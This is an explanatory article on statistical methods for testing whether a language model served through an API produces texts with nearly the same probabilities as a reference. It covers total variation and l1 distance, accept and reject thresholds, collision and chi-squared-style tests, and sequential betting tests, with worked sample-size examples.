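# Testing whether a language model's output distribution is close to a reference distribution in total variation or l1 distance

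## What is compared and what the test must decide

Closeness testing of a language model means deciding, from queries alone, whether the model produces texts with nearly the same probabilities as a reference. Testers usually access the model through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt and returns a reply. The reference may be the weights the model's developer published, or the same service a month earlier. The methods come from distribution testing, a field between statistics and theoretical computer science that studies how many random samples are needed to answer a question about a distribution.

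Users have reason to check a model served through an API, because the provider can quantize it (store its weights at lower precision to cut costs), watermark its output or fine-tune it without notice (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024, *Model Equality Testing*). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving it. It also notes that an altered system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025; the explanations given were rogue employees twice and a bad update once. Benchmark scores catch only some of these changes, because benchmarks typically take the most likely token at every step and ignore the rest of the distribution, while many users sample from all of it.

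### How a model gives a probability to a text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256 of them. At each step the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. The server draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text x of L tokens is therefore a product:

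P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 as the first token, a full stop has probability 0.5 after "Yes", and the end marker has probability 0.9 after the full stop, then the reply "Yes." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. Every possible text has a probability calculated this way, and these probabilities, which add up to 1, form the output distribution, P.

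With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are more than 10^255 possible sequences of 50 tokens. Only a few tokens are plausible at any one position, though, and servers often keep only the most likely candidates. For Alibaba's Qwen models, which have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, the developers recommend sampling from the top 20 (Price, Tian and colleagues, *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, 2026). The largest number of candidates for any next token, K, greatly affects the resources some tests need.

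P depends on the model's weights, decoding settings such as temperature and truncation, the system prompt, and the underlying software. The same weights at two temperatures have different output distributions, and a test will distinguish them, so Gao and colleagues use the same decoding settings on both sides. A test on P can detect a change but can't identify which of these factors caused it.

Even the next-token probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw the returned probabilities fluctuate around their averages. A server handles requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different processors. Price and colleagues define the true next-token distribution as the average of the fluctuating ones. This makes P well defined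 again, but they have to assume that repeated readings are independent.

The auditor may fix one prompt, in which case P is a distribution over replies to it. Alternatively, the auditor may choose a distribution π over prompts, draw a prompt x from it, collect a reply y, and treat the pair (x, y) as the outcome, which has probability π(x) P(y | x). In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 random 100-character passages from Wikipedia in five languages, with an instruction to continue the paragraph for up to 50 tokens. Chauvin and colleagues used a single one-letter prompt and a one-token reply. A verdict covers only the prompts tested, so a provider that served a different model for certain kinds of query would pass any test that left those queries out.

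### Where the reference comes from

The reference distribution, Q, is what P is supposed to match. Open-weight models are the most convenient case because the auditor can download the weights and run them locally, drawing as many texts from Q as needed and computing Q(x) for any text x. Serving programs produce slightly different output distributions even from identical weights, so Q is strictly the distribution the weights produce on one particular set-up.

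With a closed model, the natural reference is an earlier snapshot of the same API. The auditor then knows Q only through the replies saved at the time, and may be unable to collect more. For example, Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, could not complete their results for mistral-large-3-675b because the provider retired the model halfway through the evaluation.

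Their own reference is instead a formal specification. They took a tiny computer with five instructions, enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, and gave shorter programs more weight. This let them compute the exact probability of each possible next symbol in a program's output, given the symbols so far, and compare it with a language model's next-token probabilities. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weighted automaton as the reference. A weighted automaton is a finite set of states with a number on each transition between them. A string's weight is found by multiplying the numbers along each path that spells it, then adding the products. If a model's output distribution is close enough to an automaton's, one can reason about the automaton instead, using existing verification tools.

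Such a test measures a model's agreement with the chosen Q, and distance from Q is not the same as error. Ozelim and Zenil never told the models about their machine or its weighting. On the continuation tasks they had selected, their exact reference predicted the next symbol worse than a simple baseline did, with an average loss of 2.65 bits against 1.59.

Finally, for multiple-choice questions, Q can be the share of survey respondents who picked each answer. How precisely the auditor knows Q depends mainly on the number of respondents.

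### The distance between two distributions

Take a survey question with three answers.

| Answer | P (audited model) | Q (reference) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Disagree | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is 0.20 here. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they have no outcome in common. The total variation (TV) distance is half the l1 distance, so it is 0.10 here and ranges from 0 to 1. For full texts, the sum is over every possible text. Both distances are common, and a paper may switch between them, so a threshold needs to be labeled as TV or l1, since 0.1 in TV is 0.2 in l1.

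An event is any set of texts, such as all replies that contain code or all refusals. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. In the table, that event is "Agree", with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, and no other set of answers has a larger difference. A TV distance of 0.10 therefore means that no yes-or-no property of a reply can differ in frequency by more than ten percentage points. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can also differ by at most 0.10. But TV bounds only the absolute change in probability, so at a TV distance of 0.001, a dangerous reply that the reference never gives could still appear once in a thousand queries.

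TV also measures how well an auditor can guess which model produced a text. Suppose a fair coin picks one of the two models, and the auditor sees a single text drawn from it. The best strategy is to name the model that gives the text the higher probability, and this guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. In the example, the auditor answers "audited model" on seeing "Agree" and "reference" otherwise, and is right with probability (0.50 + 0.60)/2, or 55%. If the distributions were identical, the probability would be 50%. Seeing more texts from the same model improves the guess, and a test relies on this improvement.

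When outcomes are pairs of prompt and reply, the l1 distance is the average of the distances on each prompt, weighted by the prompt's probability. This average can hide a large difference on a single prompt. If a model's l1 distance from the reference is 1.0 on one of 25 equally likely prompts and 0 on the other 24, the distance over pairs is 0.04.

The distance also depends on the unit of text. Models with different vocabularies can't be compared token by token, so Gao and colleagues compare them character by character. Several token sequences can spell the same string, and combining their probabilities can reduce the distance but never increase it.

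Practitioners more often report another quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

In the example, the KL divergence is about 0.021. The KL divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum, over positions, of the divergence between their next-token distributions, averaged over beginnings drawn from P. An auditor who can read next-token probabilities under both distributions can therefore estimate it one token at a time. TV distance does not add up this way. If P picks each of two tokens with a fair coin and Q uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the TV distance is 0.10 after one token and 0.11 after two, while the KL divergence doubles.

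A serious drawback of KL for auditing is that it becomes infinite as soon as P allows a text that Q excludes. In the minimal case, given by Price and colleagues, P produces an outcome with some tiny probability and Q never does, so TV equals that probability and KL is infinite. Truncation often causes this. A server that samples from the top 30 tokens has infinite divergence from one that samples from the top 20, however rarely it uses the extra ten. A server that has stopped blocking a list of swear words likewise has infinite divergence from one that still blocks it. No finite sample can determine KL, because it depends on whether some very rare token is possible at all. TV is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL guarantees a small TV, but KL can be large even when TV is small. KL does have the advantage that it keeps growing when two models are very different, while TV levels off near 1.

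A useful distance has to add up differences over many texts, because language models differ mostly by small changes to the probabilities of a great many texts. The largest difference in any single text's probability is therefore a poor measure for long texts. Suppose Q spreads its probability evenly over a million texts, and P doubles the probability of half of them and sets the other half to zero. No text's probability changes by more than one in a million, yet the TV distance is 0.5 and the auditor in the guessing game is right three times out of four. Probability is spread even more thinly over real replies. A text of 50 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10^-15.

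### What the test must decide

The auditor sets three numbers in advance. The accept threshold, ε1, is the l1 distance up to which the test must accept, and the reject threshold, ε2, is the larger distance from which it must reject. The failure probability, δ, limits how often bad luck in the draws may lead to a wrong verdict. In the formulation of Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, the test must satisfy two conditions:

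- if the l1 distance between P and Q is at most ε1, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if the l1 distance is at least ε2, it rejects with probability at least 1 − δ.

The test guarantees nothing when the distance lies between the two thresholds. With ε1 = 0.1, ε2 = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the survey example has a distance of 0.20, so the test may accept or reject it, and may give different verdicts on different runs, without either counting as a mistake. The gap is necessary because no fixed number of samples can reliably separate a distance just below a single cut-off from one just above it. Because of the gap, accepting is evidence only that the distance is below 0.3, and rejecting is evidence only that it is above 0.1.

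When the auditor knows Q exactly and ε1 is zero, the problem is called identity testing. The test must accept a perfect copy of Q and reject any distribution at least ε2 away, but it may give either answer when the distance is between zero and ε2. When ε1 is above zero, the problem is called tolerant testing. If the auditor has only samples from Q, for example from an earlier snapshot of an API, the problem is two-sample testing, which Canonne and colleagues call equivalence testing. It also has tolerant and non-tolerant versions.

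Most published tests of commercial APIs guarantee less. Gao and colleagues test whether P equals Q and fix the chance of rejecting a true match at 5%. Their accept threshold is zero and they set no reject threshold, so they don't state a distance at which the test is sure to detect a difference. Chauvin and colleagues use the same definition, though they write that an auditor should ideally be able to set the detection threshold according to the size of change that matters.

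An auditor can also estimate the l1 distance and compare the estimate with the midpoint between ε1 and ε2. This gives the correct answer in both guaranteed cases if the estimate is off by less than half the gap between ε1 and ε2. For l1 thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, that means an error below 0.1 in l1, or 0.05 in TV.

### What the auditor can see

The difficulty of the test depends on what the API reveals. With sample-only access, the auditor sends a prompt and gets back only complete texts. With prefix sampling access, the auditor can also choose the beginning of a reply and draw the next token after it, as many times as needed. With log-probability access, the auditor can choose a beginning and read the probability of every candidate for the next token, usually as a logarithm. Each kind of access includes the one before it, because an auditor who can read the probabilities can draw tokens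 from them, and one who can draw next tokens can string them together into complete texts.

Every text API offers the first kind. Price and colleagues call the second a natural model of closed commercial systems, but an API may not offer it. A chat API puts the auditor's text into the user's turn, and the model can continue a half-written reply only if the interface accepts one.

Log-probabilities have become harder to get from the leading closed models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gives the record up to March 2026:

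| Model | Release | Log-probabilities | Most tokens listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | no | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | yes | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | – |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | no | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | in some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | no | – |
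| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | in some configurations | 5 |
| all Claude models | – | no | – |

xAI, the maker of Grok, returned them for all its available models when Chauvin and colleagues checked in 2025. Hidden reasoning complicates the matter in any case, since the probability of the visible reply is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have preceded it, and one reading covers only the reasoning that the model happened to write.

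Open-weight models served by third parties are a better source of log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token, including endpoints for Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists documented limits of 20 for OpenAI, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Documented limits are not a safe guide, though, since Hsiao lists a limit of 5 for OpenAI's newer models.

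Even an API that returns these numbers seldom gives the full access that the theory assumes. A list of 5 or 20 tokens leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) warns that the API may also rescale the listed probabilities to sum to 1, or use sampling settings that make the frequencies of replies differ from the reported probabilities. The second problem arises easily because log-probabilities normally describe the model at temperature 1, whatever temperature the server samples at. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed APIs return log-probabilities for the tokens they generate but not for text that the user supplies. The auditor can then learn the probability of the API's own replies, but not the probability that its model would assign to a reply from the reference.

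A tester often has more access to one distribution than to the other. An auditor checking an open-weight model served through a commercial API can read Q's probabilities from a local copy, but may see only finished replies from P. Some tests use this imbalance. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues that takes one reply per prompt from the API, typically draws 100 from the local copy, and checks where the API's tokens rank among the local copy's probabilities.

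## Why a test needs two thresholds, and why accepting takes more evidence than rejecting

No fixed number of samples is enough to test whether the l1 distance between P and Q is at most a single threshold ε, if the test must be right at least two times in three whether the distance is above ε or not. This is because two possible distributions for P can be almost identical even when one is within ε of Q and the other is not.

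### Why one threshold is not enough

Let P₀ be a distribution at l1 distance ε from Q, so the test must accept it. Moving probability η/2 from one text to another, in a way that increases the distance from Q to ε + η, gives a distribution P₁ that the test must reject. But P₀ and P₁ are only η apart in l1, or η/2 in TV.

The TV distance between the distributions of N samples from P₀ and N samples from P₁ is at most the sum of the single-sample distances, Nη/2. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) derives this bound from a coupling, a way of drawing from both distributions together. One can draw a text from each so that the two differ with probability only η/2. After N such draws, the probability that at least one pair differs is at most Nη/2. If no pair differs, the test has the same data in both cases and returns the same verdict. Its probability of accepting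 therefore differs by at most Nη/2 between P₀ and P₁.

The rule requires the test to accept P₀ with probability at least 2/3 and P₁ with probability at most 1/3. This means that Nη/2 must be at least 1/3, so

N ≥ 2/(3η)

Since η can be as small as one likes, the required N has no upper limit.

The true cost usually grows faster, as 1/η². Suppose a model can answer a prompt only with "Yes" or "No", so that it behaves like a biased coin. Let P₀ give "Yes" with probability 1/2 − η/4 and P₁ with probability 1/2 + η/4, and let Q lie a further ε/2 below P₀. These distributions have the distances that the argument needs. Over N replies, the gap between the expected numbers of "Yes" grows in proportion to N, but the random spread of each number grows as √N, so the two become distinguishable only at the rate √N. Kontorovich proves that the TV distance between the two collections is at most √N × η/2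 in this symmetric case. Two-thirds reliability therefore needs N ≥ 4/(9η²). In practice the auditor can take a majority vote of the replies, which needs somewhat more:

| Gap η (l1) | "Yes" under P₀ and P₁ | General bound, 2/(3η) | Bound for this coin, 4/(9η²) | Replies a majority vote needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 4 | 12 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 0.495 and 0.505 | 34 | 1,112 | about 1,860 |
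| 0.002 | 0.4995 and 0.5005 | 334 | 111,112 | about 186,000 |

Using two thresholds removes the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. With an accept threshold of 0.1 and a reject threshold of 0.3, the test never has to separate distributions less than 0.2 apart, and 19 replies are enough in this example. Requiring a failure probability of 5% raises the number to about 270. Two-thirds reliability is only a convention. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014) point out in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* that repeating a test and taking the majority verdict lowers the failure probability to any δ and multiplies the number of samples by a factor of order log(1/δ).

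The argument also holds when ε is zero. Fawzi, Garivier and colleagues (2022) note in *Sequential algorithms for testing identity and closeness of distributions* that no test can separate P = Q from P ≠ Q in finite time, which is why identity testing has a reject threshold above zero.

### One event justifies a rejection

TV distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. So if their probabilities for one event differ by Δ, the TV distance is at least Δ and the l1 distance is at least 2Δ, regardless of how the distributions compare on other texts.

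Suppose the reference refuses a certain request in 2% of its replies, and the auditor decides in advance to count refusals. Of 1,000 replies from the audited model, 120 are refusals. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 95% confidence that the model's true refusal rate is at least 8.1%. The TV distance is then at least 0.061 and the l1 distance at least 0.12. If the accept threshold is an l1 distance of 0.1, the auditor can reject. The same 1,000 replies are enough whether the model has a thousand possible replies or 10^255.

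Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, give the number of samples needed to confirm a known event. Up to a constant factor, it is

ln(1/δ) × (1/Δ + τ/Δ²)

where τ is an upper limit on the event's probability multiplied by the probability of its complement. The number of possible outcomes, k, does not appear. For an event with a probability near one half, τ is about 1/4 and the cost is of order 1/Δ². For an event that is rare under both distributions, τ is small and the cost can fall to order 1/Δ. A change from 50% to 51% takes on the order of 10,000 replies to confirm. If the reference never gives a certain kind of reply and the audited model gives it 1% of the time, 100 replies contain at least one with probability 63%, and one is enough to prove that P differs from Q.

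Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, cover both cases with one formula. If an event has probability p under one distribution and q under the other, then the TV distance between the records of whether it occurred in each of N samples is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of

1, N|p − q| and √N |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))

Accepting is harder because a small TV distance means that every event has nearly the same probability under both models. Two models with the same refusal rate may still differ in how often they write insecure code or recommend a particular product. With k possible texts there are 2^k events, and agreement on some of them sets no upper limit on the difference in the rest. An auditor can therefore get a lower bound on the distance by counting how often one well-chosen event occurs, but an upper bound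 has to cover all the events.

### Finding the event can be expensive

The easy rejection above depended on knowing which event to count. If the auditor instead searches the 1,000 replies for the most unusual-looking event, some event will show a large difference by chance, even when P equals Q. Gerber and colleagues avoid this by using half the data to find a set of outcomes that seems more common under one distribution, and the other half to check whether it is. Similarly, in the discovery of the Higgs boson, physicists trained a classifier on simulated collisions, then counted how many real collisions fell in the region it had selected.

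Finding a set of texts that reveals a difference can take far more replies than checking a set already known to reveal it. In the earlier example, the reference spreads its probability evenly over a million texts and the model produces only half of them, so the TV distance is 0.5. An auditor who knew which half to count would need only a handful of replies, because all of them would fall in it. If the auditor instead picks half the texts at random, the difference will typically be about 0.0005, which takes millions of replies to confirm. *Pan-Private Uniformity Testing* (2019) uses a general result for evenly spread references, which says that with a small constant probability, a random half of the k outcomes shows a difference of at least TV/√(5k).

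A sample as small as 100 replies would not justify either verdict. With either model, the auditor would see 100 different texts about 99% of the time, and could not tell which half they came from without already knowing it.

Rejecting takes few samples once someone has found an event whose probability differs clearly between the two distributions, but a test with guarantees must also handle cases in which such an event is hard to find. Canonne and colleagues' worst-case sample counts, of order √k for an exact match and nearly k for substantial tolerance, therefore apply to the whole test and not only to accepting.

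The auditor can skip the search if they suspect that a provider has replaced a model with one particular quantized version and can compute probabilities under both. The auditor then counts the sampled texts that the quantized version makes more likely than the original does. The number of samples needed depends on how far apart the two models' distributions are, not on k. However, a negative result rules out only that substitute.

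### Grouping texts into categories

Auditors often sort replies into a few categories, such as refusals and answers, or short and long. This can reduce the distance between P and Q but never increase it. For any category C,

|P(C) − Q(C)| ≤ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over the texts x in C

because positive and negative differences within a category cancel. Adding up over the categories gives the result for the l1 distance. It is a case of what information theorists call the data processing inequality, which covers any processing of the replies, including cutting them off after 50 tokens or scoring them with a classifier.

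How much of the distance remains depends on the grouping. In the survey example, where the l1 distance is 0.20, P is above Q by 0.10 on "Agree" and below it by 0.05 on each of the other two answers. Merging "Neither" with "Disagree" leaves the distance at 0.20, because both differences have the same sign. Merging "Agree" with "Neither" halves it to 0.10, because the shortfall on "Neither" cancels half of the excess on "Agree". Two categories keep the whole distance if one contains exactly the texts that are more likely under P than under Q, but the auditor usually doesn't know which texts those are.

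Grouping without that knowledge can hide almost all of the distance. If the auditor sorts the million texts of the earlier example into 100 random categories, the l1 distance falls from 1.0 to about 0.008. *Private Distribution Testing with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2023) states the general result, known as domain compression, that randomly grouping k outcomes into k′ categories keeps, with constant probability, at least a share of the TV distance proportional to √(k′/k). In this example, √(k′/k) is 1%.

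A large enough difference in category frequencies therefore justifies rejecting the full output distribution, but agreement justifies accepting only the category frequencies. This is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model refuses as often as it used to. If the test accepts, that is a valid verdict about refusal rates, but it would be a mistake to report it as closeness of the full output distributions.

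### What a test of equality leaves open

Many statistical tests, including most of those run on commercial APIs, only check whether the data would be surprising if P equaled Q. Failing to reject equality does not show that P and Q are close. Suppose the reference answers "Yes" 40% of the time and the audited model 55%, an l1 distance of 0.3. With 20 replies, a test at the 5% level rejects equality if at least 13 or at most 3 are "Yes", so the audited model passes about three audits in four. An auditor who wanted the model to pass could make that more likely by collecting fewer replies.

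Failing to reject supports acceptance only if the test has enough samples to reject, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution at distance ε2 or more. A test that meets this condition is a full identity test.

Rejecting equality doesn't show that the distance is above ε1, let alone ε2. If the audited model answers "Yes" 41% of the time, the l1 distance is 0.02, well below an accept threshold of 0.1, but with 100,000 replies the test will reject equality almost every time. A very small p-value (the probability of data at least this extreme if P equals Q) may reflect a large difference or only a large sample. Canonne and colleagues report that statisticians have long criticized tests of exact equality, and recommend testing against a set of acceptable distributions instead. An accept threshold above zero defines such a set.

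### Stopping early

The tests so far fix the number of samples in advance. A sequential test draws samples one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so it can use fewer samples in easy cases. Fawzi and colleagues analyzed sequential versions of identity testing and two-sample testing, both with an accept threshold of zero.

Their two-sample test for a small number of outcomes works as follows. Let θ be the reject threshold in TV, which is ε2/2. After t samples from each distribution, the test computes S, the TV distance between the two sets of observed frequencies, and a margin of error:

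m = √( ln(2^(k−1) t(t+1)/δ) / t )

The test rejects if S is above m and accepts if S is at most θ − m. Otherwise, it draws another sample from each distribution. The margin includes the factor 2^(k−1) because it has to hold for every event at once, and t(t+1) because the test checks the data after every draw.

When δ is very small compared with 1/2^k, the number of samples depends mainly on δ and the distance. The table gives the main term for θ = 0.1 (TV) and δ = one in a million, leaving out smaller terms that raise the actual numbers:

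| Test and true distance d (TV) | Main term | Samples from each distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, any distance | 4 ln(1/δ)/θ² | about 5,500 |
| Sequential, P = Q | ln(1/δ)/θ² | about 1,400 on average |
| Sequential, d = 0.2 | ln(1/δ)/d² | about 350 on average |
| Sequential, d = 0.4 | ln(1/δ)/d² | about 90 on average |

When P equals Q, the sequential test needs a quarter as many samples as a test of fixed size because it can accept with a wider margin. The fixed-size test compares S with the midpoint, θ/2, so its margin must shrink to θ/2 to make both verdicts safe. The sequential test can accept once its margin is slightly below θ, and doubling the margin divides the number of samples by four.

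The number of samples needed to reject depends on the actual distance between the distributions, so the test quickly catches a provider that swaps in a very different model. Accepting requires a number of samples that depends on θ, even for a perfect copy, because the test must still rule out a distribution just beyond the reject threshold.

For larger numbers of outcomes, Fawzi and colleagues use another statistic and get a similar result. The number of samples has the same form as for the best test with a fixed sample count, but with the reject threshold θ replaced by the larger of θ and the distance d. If d is twice θ, the test needs fewer samples by a factor of about 2.5 to 4. They also prove that stopping early saves at most a constant factor in the worst case.

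Fawzi and colleagues warn that running ordinary tests with reject thresholds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on until one rejects does not estimate the distance and can't be used for tolerant testing. Each test may give either answer when the distance lies between zero and its threshold, so the test at 1/4 can reject even when the true distance is 0.01.

An auditor who monitors an API continuously can set the reject threshold to zero. The test then never accepts, and it rejects once it has enough evidence of any difference. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) describes recent betting tests of this kind. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new sample, at odds that would be fair if P equaled Q. If P does equal Q, the chance that the test's wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the test rejects when it reaches 20.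 The auditor can check after every reply without raising the false alarm rate above 5%, whereas repeating an ordinary 5% test every day would eventually produce a false alarm. But a year without a rejection isn't enough on its own to accept, because there is no particular distance that the test is guaranteed to have detected by then.

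## Telling an exact match from a distant one

When Q is known exactly and the accept threshold is zero, identity testing over k outcomes takes on the order of √k/ε2² samples. For example, an auditor might send a Qwen model the same prompt N times and record a one-token answer each time, to tell P = Q from an l1 distance of at least ε2 = 0.1. With the model's vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, the formula gives N of about 39,000, leaving out a constant factor.

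### Comparing frequencies token by token

The obvious method is to estimate each token's probability from its frequency and add up the differences from Q. Suppose Q is uniform, so that every token has probability 1/k. Each token then appears N/k times on average, give or take √(N/k), and its frequency is off by about 1/√(Nk) even if P equals Q. Over k tokens, these errors add up to an l1 distance of about √(k/N). Keeping that below ε2 takes about

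N = k/ε2²

answers, which is 15 million here. Canonne (2020), in *A Survey on Distribution Testing*, gives the same order for learning any distribution over k outcomes to accuracy ε2.

With only 39,000 answers, about 77% of the vocabulary would never appear. Even if the model matched Q exactly, the observed frequencies would be at an l1 distance of about 1.55 from Q.

### Counting coincidences

The auditor only needs to know whether the total change is large, not which tokens have changed. The collision test therefore counts the pairs of answers that are the same token and ignores individual token frequencies. N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability Σ P(x)².

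Let d(x) be the difference between P(x) and 1/k. These differences sum to zero, so

Σ P(x)² = 1/k + Σ d(x)²

A uniform P therefore produces the fewest matches. If the l1 distance is at least ε2, then Σ d(x)² is at least ε2²/k, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It equals ε2²/k when every token's probability is off by the same amount, for example when half the tokens are 10% more likely under P than under Q and the other half are 10% less likely. The expected number of matches is N²/(2k) when P = Q, and at least 1 + ε2² times that when P is far away. The cut-off is halfway between N²/(2k) and (1 + ε2²)N²/(2k).

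When P = Q, the variance of the count is about equal to its mean, so the standard deviation is N/√(2k). The gap between the two expected counts is N²ε2²/(2k). It grows faster than the standard deviation, and overtakes it at

N = √(2k)/ε2²

The square root of k appears because the number of pairs grows as N². For the one-token answer, the numbers are:

| | 39,000 answers | 195,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
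| Pairs of answers | 760 million | 19 billion |
| Expected matches if P = Q | 5,015 | 125,376 |
| Expected matches at l1 distance 0.1, at least | 5,065 | 126,630 |
| Cut-off | 5,040 | 126,003 |
| Standard deviation | 71 | 354 |
| Chance of a wrong verdict | about 36% | about 4% |

So 39,000 answers fall just short of two-thirds reliability, and five times as many are enough for most purposes.

When P is far from uniform, a few very common tokens can greatly increase the variance of the count, but they also raise its expected value. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, prove that the rise in expected value outweighs the rise in variance, and that 3,200 √k/ε2² samples are enough to give the right verdict with probability at least 3/4. Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron, who introduced the test, had proved only that √k/ε2⁴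 samples were enough. The constant of 3,200 is far too conservative for planning an audit. Here it would require 125 million answers, more than comparing frequencies one by one would take.

Other ways of counting coincidences also work. *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* (Paninski) counts the outcomes that appear exactly once, which are fewer when there are more repeats. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2017) shows that even the l1 distance between the observed frequencies and Q works, provided the auditor compares it with the value expected from a perfect copy and not with ε2. With fewer samples than tokens, this distance depends only on how many tokens never appeared. In the example with 39,000 answers, it averages about 1.5465 for a perfect copy and 1.5470 when half the tokens are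 10% more likely and half are 10% less likely.

### Why no test needs far fewer samples

Paninski proves that √k/ε2² samples are also necessary, up to a constant. The proof uses a vocabulary divided into pairs of tokens, with a fair coin flip for each pair to choose which token gets probability (1 + ε2)/k and which gets (1 − ε2)/k. Every P made this way is at l1 distance ε2 from the uniform Q, so the test must reject it.

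The auditor doesn't know how the coins fell. A single answer from a token pair therefore gives no evidence, since either token could be the likelier one. Evidence comes only when two answers fall in the same token pair. Under Q, they are the same token half the time. Under the altered P, they are the same with probability

((1 + ε2)² + (1 − ε2)²)/4 = (1 + ε2²)/2

which is 50.5% in the example. Telling a 50.5% coin from a fair one takes on the order of 1/ε2⁴ flips, or 10,000. N answers contain about N²/k such coincidences, so N must be of order √k/ε2².

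Paninski's formal argument compares N answers from Q with N answers from a randomly altered P, and bounds the l1 distance between the two collections by

√(exp(N²ε2⁴/k) − 1)

A test that is right two times in three needs this distance to be at least 2/3. That requires N ≥ 0.61 √k/ε2², or about 23,600 answers in the example. When Q is uniform, this limit applies to every statistic.

### An uneven reference

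Next-token distributions are rarely uniform, and a raw count of matches is not very informative when one token is much more common than the rest. One remedy, due to Goldreich, is to split each outcome into a number of slots proportional to its probability under Q. If Q gives three answers the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they get five, three and two slots, and the auditor puts each sample in a random slot belonging to its answer. If P equals Q, every slot is equally likely, so the auditor can check for a match by applying the collision test to the slots. The version that Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) use turns any Q over k outcomes into a uniform distribution over 6k slots, with a reject threshold of ε2/3. This multiplies √k/ε2² by about 22 but doesn't change its order.

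Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, instead compare each count with its own expected value. If token x appears n(x) times, their statistic is

Z = Σ [ (n(x) − N Q(x))² − n(x) ] / Q(x)^(2/3)

The squared difference is positive even for a perfect copy, because counts fluctuate. Subtracting n(x) cancels this effect on average and leaves N²(P(x) − Q(x))² as the expected numerator. Writing A for Σ Q(x)^(2/3), the test works as follows:

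- If P = Q, the expected value of Z is zero and its standard deviation is N√(2A).
- If the l1 distance is at least ε2, the expected value is at least N²ε2²/A, again by Cauchy–Schwarz.
- The cut-off is 4N√A. This is about 2.8 standard deviations above zero, so a perfect copy exceeds it at most one time in eight.

The expected value for a distant P passes the cut-off once N is a few times A^(3/2)/ε2². For a uniform Q, A is k^(1/3), so A^(3/2) is √k. Any other Q over k outcomes gives a smaller value, so √k/ε2² is enough for every Q, up to a constant. The full proof must also bound the variance when P is far from Q, which leads to inequalities so complicated that Valiant and Valiant wrote a program to prove them.

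Z is a modified version of Pearson's 1900 chi-squared statistic, which divides each squared difference by the expected count without first subtracting a term that depends on the data, as Z does. A token with an expected count of 0.001 that appears once adds about 1,000 to Pearson's statistic, even though a few such tokens are bound to appear when the vocabulary is large. In Z, the numerator for that token is almost zero whether it appears once or not at all, so the token contributes much only if it appears more than once.

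The power of 2/3 also gives rare answers less weight than Pearson's statistic does. In an example from Valiant and Valiant, Q gives two answers a probability of 1/4 each and divides the other half among n/2 rare answers. P differs only in giving the two common answers probabilities of 1/8 and 3/8. Counting the first answer alone would reveal this difference in about 100 samples. With Pearson's statistic, noise from the rare answers hides it until there are on the order of n^(2/3) samples, which is thousands when n is 100,000.

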